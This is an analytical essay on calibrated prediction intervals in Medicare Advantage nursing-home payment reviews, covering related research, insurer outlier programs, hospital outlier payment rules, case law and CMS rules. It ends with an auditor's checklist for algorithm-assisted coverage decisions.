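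Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, point out that when a guarantee covers decisions on average, good results from safe decisions can offset errors in risky ones. Suppose a plan reviews 1,000 patients, continues payment for 900 and stops it for 100. A guarantee that 90 percent of all decisions turn out well would still hold if all 900 continuations were right and all 100 stops were wrong. Their method calibrates a separate threshold for each action, so the plan would also have to meet the 90 percent target among the stops.

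Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, measure harmful actions as a share of patients who have a serious condition. On COVID-19 X-rays, adding a penalty for these errors lowered the rate from 4.68 to 0.54 percent but tripled the modeled cost. Their method does not certify a claim when the evidence is thin. It made no errors on 42 patients with a rare skin cancer, but the researchers refused to state that the error rate was below 5 percent because they were testing many policies at once and the data allowed a rate as high as 21.6 percent. For a single test planned in advance, 59 patients without an error would be enough to support that claim.

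An insurer could check its decisions to stop payment by having outside clinicians examine 59 randomly chosen patients on the day payment ended. If the clinicians agreed with every decision to stop payment, the plan could state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one stop in 20 was wrong. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee valid at any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

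### Do people decide better with a range?

In the experiment closest to a payment review, *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 people to choose when to walk to a bus stop. Leaving late risked missing the bus and leaving early wasted time, so the two errors had different costs. Each participant made up to 40 choices, saw the result of each one and earned money accordingly.

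Some participants saw only a predicted arrival time. Others saw a range, a sentence with a probability, or a chart of possible arrival times. The best display was a chart of 50 dots, each standing for a 2 percent chance. By the end, participants who used it made choices worth 97 percent of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only the predicted time, and their choices were more consistent.

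A sentence with one probability was less dependable. An 85 percent statement did about as well as showing no uncertainty, while 60 and 99 percent statements came close to the better displays. A single percentage suits only one trade-off between errors, so a plan that prints only a 90 percent upper bound assumes that this bound suits every reviewer's question. A chart for the running example could use 20 dots, with ten beyond day 20, five beyond day 32 and two beyond day 49.

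The participants found out within seconds whether they had missed the bus, and they did better with most displays as they practiced. Physicians reviewing payment lack this advantage because they don't normally learn whether a patient fell or had other problems after they stopped payment.

Experiments with conformal sets have mostly used labeling tasks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people can use the sets effectively, which earlier work had assumed without testing. The gains over simpler aids are small. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labeling study in which conformal sets did best on unfamiliar images, but even there they beat a plain list of the model's top guesses by only 4 percentage points. Another experiment found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. Requiring payment reviewers to choose a length of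 stay within the interval would be dangerous, because one patient in ten needs a stay longer than the upper bound.

The case for giving reviewers a range relies on good evidence from studies about buses and modest evidence from studies about pictures. None of these studies measured how a physician with 40 files and a productivity target would respond to a range.

### When the tail becomes the target

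A threshold in the tail of the distribution, rather than the middle, can still harm patients. According to a 2024 ProPublica report republished by DCReport (2024), UnitedHealth's Optum subsidiary flags patients for review if they have more than 30 psychotherapy sessions in eight months, as part of an "outlier management" strategy projected to save up to $52 million.

Eight months is about 35 weeks, so a patient in weekly therapy who misses three or four appointments will still pass 30 sessions. The threshold therefore catches standard treatment as well as extreme cases. A reviewer can't tell from a session count whether a therapist is padding the bill or a patient is recovering from severe trauma.

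An earlier version of the program, called ALERT, had more than 50 algorithms at one point, according to questions that ProPublica sent to regulators and published in 2024 with replies from CMS and the US Department of Labor (DOL). The same document describes care advocates with quotas who pressed providers and cut off care. By the end of 2021, authorities in three states had found the program illegal. Becker's Behavioral Health's *UnitedHealth mental health policies put patient care at risk* summarizes ProPublica's findings that the company then renamed the program and that care managers now call providers of heavily treated patients in around 20 state Medicaid programs. Therapists felt the calls were meant to discourage necessary care. Optum has defended its reviews as a way to keep treatment safe, effective and affordable.

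An insurer has good reason to look at unusual bills, and a phone call is milder than a refusal. But a flag becomes a limit when staff must meet a quota of reductions from the flagged group, or when a busy therapist finds it easier to stop at session 30 than to take the call. An auditor of nursing-home reviews should therefore check whether discharges cluster just before the upper bound, as well as on the predicted date.

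### Payment rules that pay more for long stays

Hospital payment systems often respond to an extreme case by adding money. If a case costs far more than the fixed payment for its diagnosis group, traditional Medicare adds an outlier payment:

outlier payment = 0.8 × (cost of the case − fixed payment − threshold)

The threshold has been between about $40,000 and $46,000 in recent years. If a case costs $95,000, with a fixed payment of $15,000 and a threshold of $40,000, the hospital receives another $32,000, which is 80% of the cost above $55,000, and absorbs the remaining $48,000. Until the late 1990s, Medicare also paid a separate supplement for unusually long stays.

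England and Germany have both set an upper trim point on length of stay for each diagnosis group, and hospitals receive a supplement for each day beyond it.

| System | Upper trim point | Running example | Patients beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Upper quartile + 1.5 × (upper quartile − lower quartile) | Day 61 | 5% |
| Germany | Mean + 2 standard deviations, or mean + a fixed number of days if that comes sooner | Day 66 | 4% |

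If the fixed number were 17 days, the German formula would set the threshold at day 43, and 14 percent of patients would stay past it. In both countries, extra payment begins at a point in the tail of the distribution. A plan that stops paying at the median instead ends payment for the half of its patients who stay longer.

These rules protect hospitals first and patients only indirectly. Below the trim point, a hospital with a fixed payment loses money on each extra day and has a reason to discharge early. The formulas also use recorded stays, so they have the same censoring problem.

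Traditional Medicare pays nursing homes by the day, so it needs no trim point, but it does reduce the rate during long stays. The physical and occupational therapy parts of the daily payment fall by 2 percent on day 21 and by another 2 percentage points every seven days, so they are 10 percent lower by day 49. This reduces the facility's profit on long stays, which insurers legitimately complain about, without leaving the patients who recover slowest with a bill. A Medicare Advantage plan that believes facilities keep patients too long could negotiate a steeper reduction.

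### What the law requires of a reviewer

The idea that other patients' recoveries can't settle one patient's claim predates the software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), Judge José Cabranes of the US District Court for the District of Connecticut considered how Medicare's contractors, known as intermediaries, decided claims for nursing-home physical therapy. They generally paid for no more than two weeks, and they stopped paying once a patient could walk 50 feet with supervision. More than 30 years later, a Texas hospital manager described the same distance in naviHealth's decisions.

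Cabranes found that patients vary considerably in how far and how fast they respond to therapy, so it is difficult to predict one patient's needs from the experience of others. He held that Medicare's regulations require an individual assessment, and he barred "rules of thumb," including refusals because a patient had needed daily therapy for more than two weeks. He also held that the contractors' practice violated the constitutional right to due process.

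Cabranes rejected the plaintiffs' request for a presumption in favor of the treating physician, and wrote that many of the refused patients might not have qualified. A contractor could still refuse coverage, but if a doctor had certified the care, it had to explain in detail why the care fell outside Medicare. The order covered traditional Medicare in Connecticut, so it doesn't bind a private plan today, but the rules for Medicare Advantage include the same principle.

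CMS issued those rules in 2023, and they took effect in January 2024. The rules, as quoted by KFF Health News, require a plan to decide medical necessity from the individual's circumstances, "as opposed to using an algorithm or software" that doesn't account for them. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before it refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case.

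In February 2024, CMS sent plans written guidance confirming what it had told STAT, that they can't end payment based on a predicted stay alone. The patient must no longer meet the requirements for that level of care when payment ends, and the plan can establish this only by reassessing the patient before it issues the notice. The same rule applies to a calibrated upper bound, so reaching day 49 is no stronger a legal ground for stopping payment than reaching day 20.

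California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated insurers from using software that bases a decision solely on a group data set, and it allows only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Maryland adopted a similar rule on group data in 2025, and an Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a physician to personally review refusals based on medical necessity. These laws mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides state regulation of the plans' benefits.

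Federal changes since then have been procedural. In an April 2025 rule, CMS confirmed that a refusal made while a patient is already receiving care can be appealed. The rule left out guardrails on artificial intelligence that CMS had proposed a few months earlier. Since January 2026, plans have had seven days instead of 14 to answer standard requests for prior authorization, and must give a specific reason for a refusal.

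Plans objected to the 2023 rule. Tim Noel, who ran UnitedHealthcare's Medicare business, told CMS that limits on utilization review would undercut the plans' ability to manage care, which was Congress's purpose in creating them. The company also said its practices already complied. Critics think the rule is weak. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy noted that it names no specific penalties, though CMS said it would audit plans and could fine them or suspend enrollment.

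In the 2026 law review article *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler argues that CMS should demand more data on refusals and make appeals easier. She also explains that "medically necessary" is a broad standard rather than a fixed list because patients differ and medicine changes, so a precise rule would wrongly exclude some people. An interval fits that standard better than a date does because it shows how much patients differ, but it can't replace the judgment the standard requires.

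### What an interval leaves unrepaired

**Incentives.** A plan saves money on every shortened stay whether the software predicts a date or a range. naviHealth's target for case managers would work just as badly with a perfectly calibrated interval. *Fox* shows how a numerical threshold can bias a decision without anyone ordering a refusal. Medicare used to protect a nursing home from liability for mistaken approvals as long as contractors later rejected no more than 5 percent of the days it had approved. Wrongly refusing a patient carried little risk, so some homes refused whenever a case was doubtful.

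A wider range does not fix weak human review. KFF Health News reports that insurers' reviewers usually don't examine patients, and that Judith Sullivan and Ken Drost received notices with some identical text even though they had different insurers. Sullivan's notice and her nH Predict report mentioned neither her wound care nor the stairs at her front door, and a wider range on the report would not have added either detail.

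Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in *Lokken*, says that UnitedHealth sent notice ten days into her nursing-home stay, when she couldn't eat solid food or walk without help. According to Ziegler's summary of the complaint, her doctor had prescribed at least three more weeks. She went home, fell three days later and returned to hospital with a severe brain bleed. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, people at her bedside could already see the facts that mattered, and a better forecast would have added little.

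An interval calibrated on past payments describes past payment practice, which may be the wrong target. In the Connecticut claims of the late 1970s, contractors refused payment in about 98 percent of initial decisions, and people who were paid rarely got more than two weeks. A well-calibrated 90 percent upper bound on paid days, built from those claims, would have been 14 days or less. It would have passed calibration tests on new claims from the same contractors while encoding the practice that the judge struck down. Only 2.4 percent of people appealed, so corrections on appeal would barely have changed the data.

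### A short list for the auditor

1. Find out what happens when the predicted date or the upper bound passes and nobody acts. Payment should continue.
2. Check that the forecast on the reviewer's screen dates from the day of the review, not from admission.
3. Read a random sample of files in which payment ended. Each should contain a recent record of what the patient could do, and a reason tied to that record.
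4. Count the notices near the predicted date. If they followed recovery in the running example, about 14 percent of stays would end between day 18 and day 22.
5. Count discharges just before the upper bound as well.
6. Send outside clinicians to examine at least 59 randomly chosen patients on the day payment stops, and report the error rate for those stops separately from the rate for all reviews.
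7. Ask how many calibration patients had a known needed stay, in total and in each group.
8. Obtain the performance targets and bonus rules of everyone who can shorten a stay.
9. Follow the patients whose payment ended for 90 days, including those who never appealed, and send the results to the reviewers who made the decisions.
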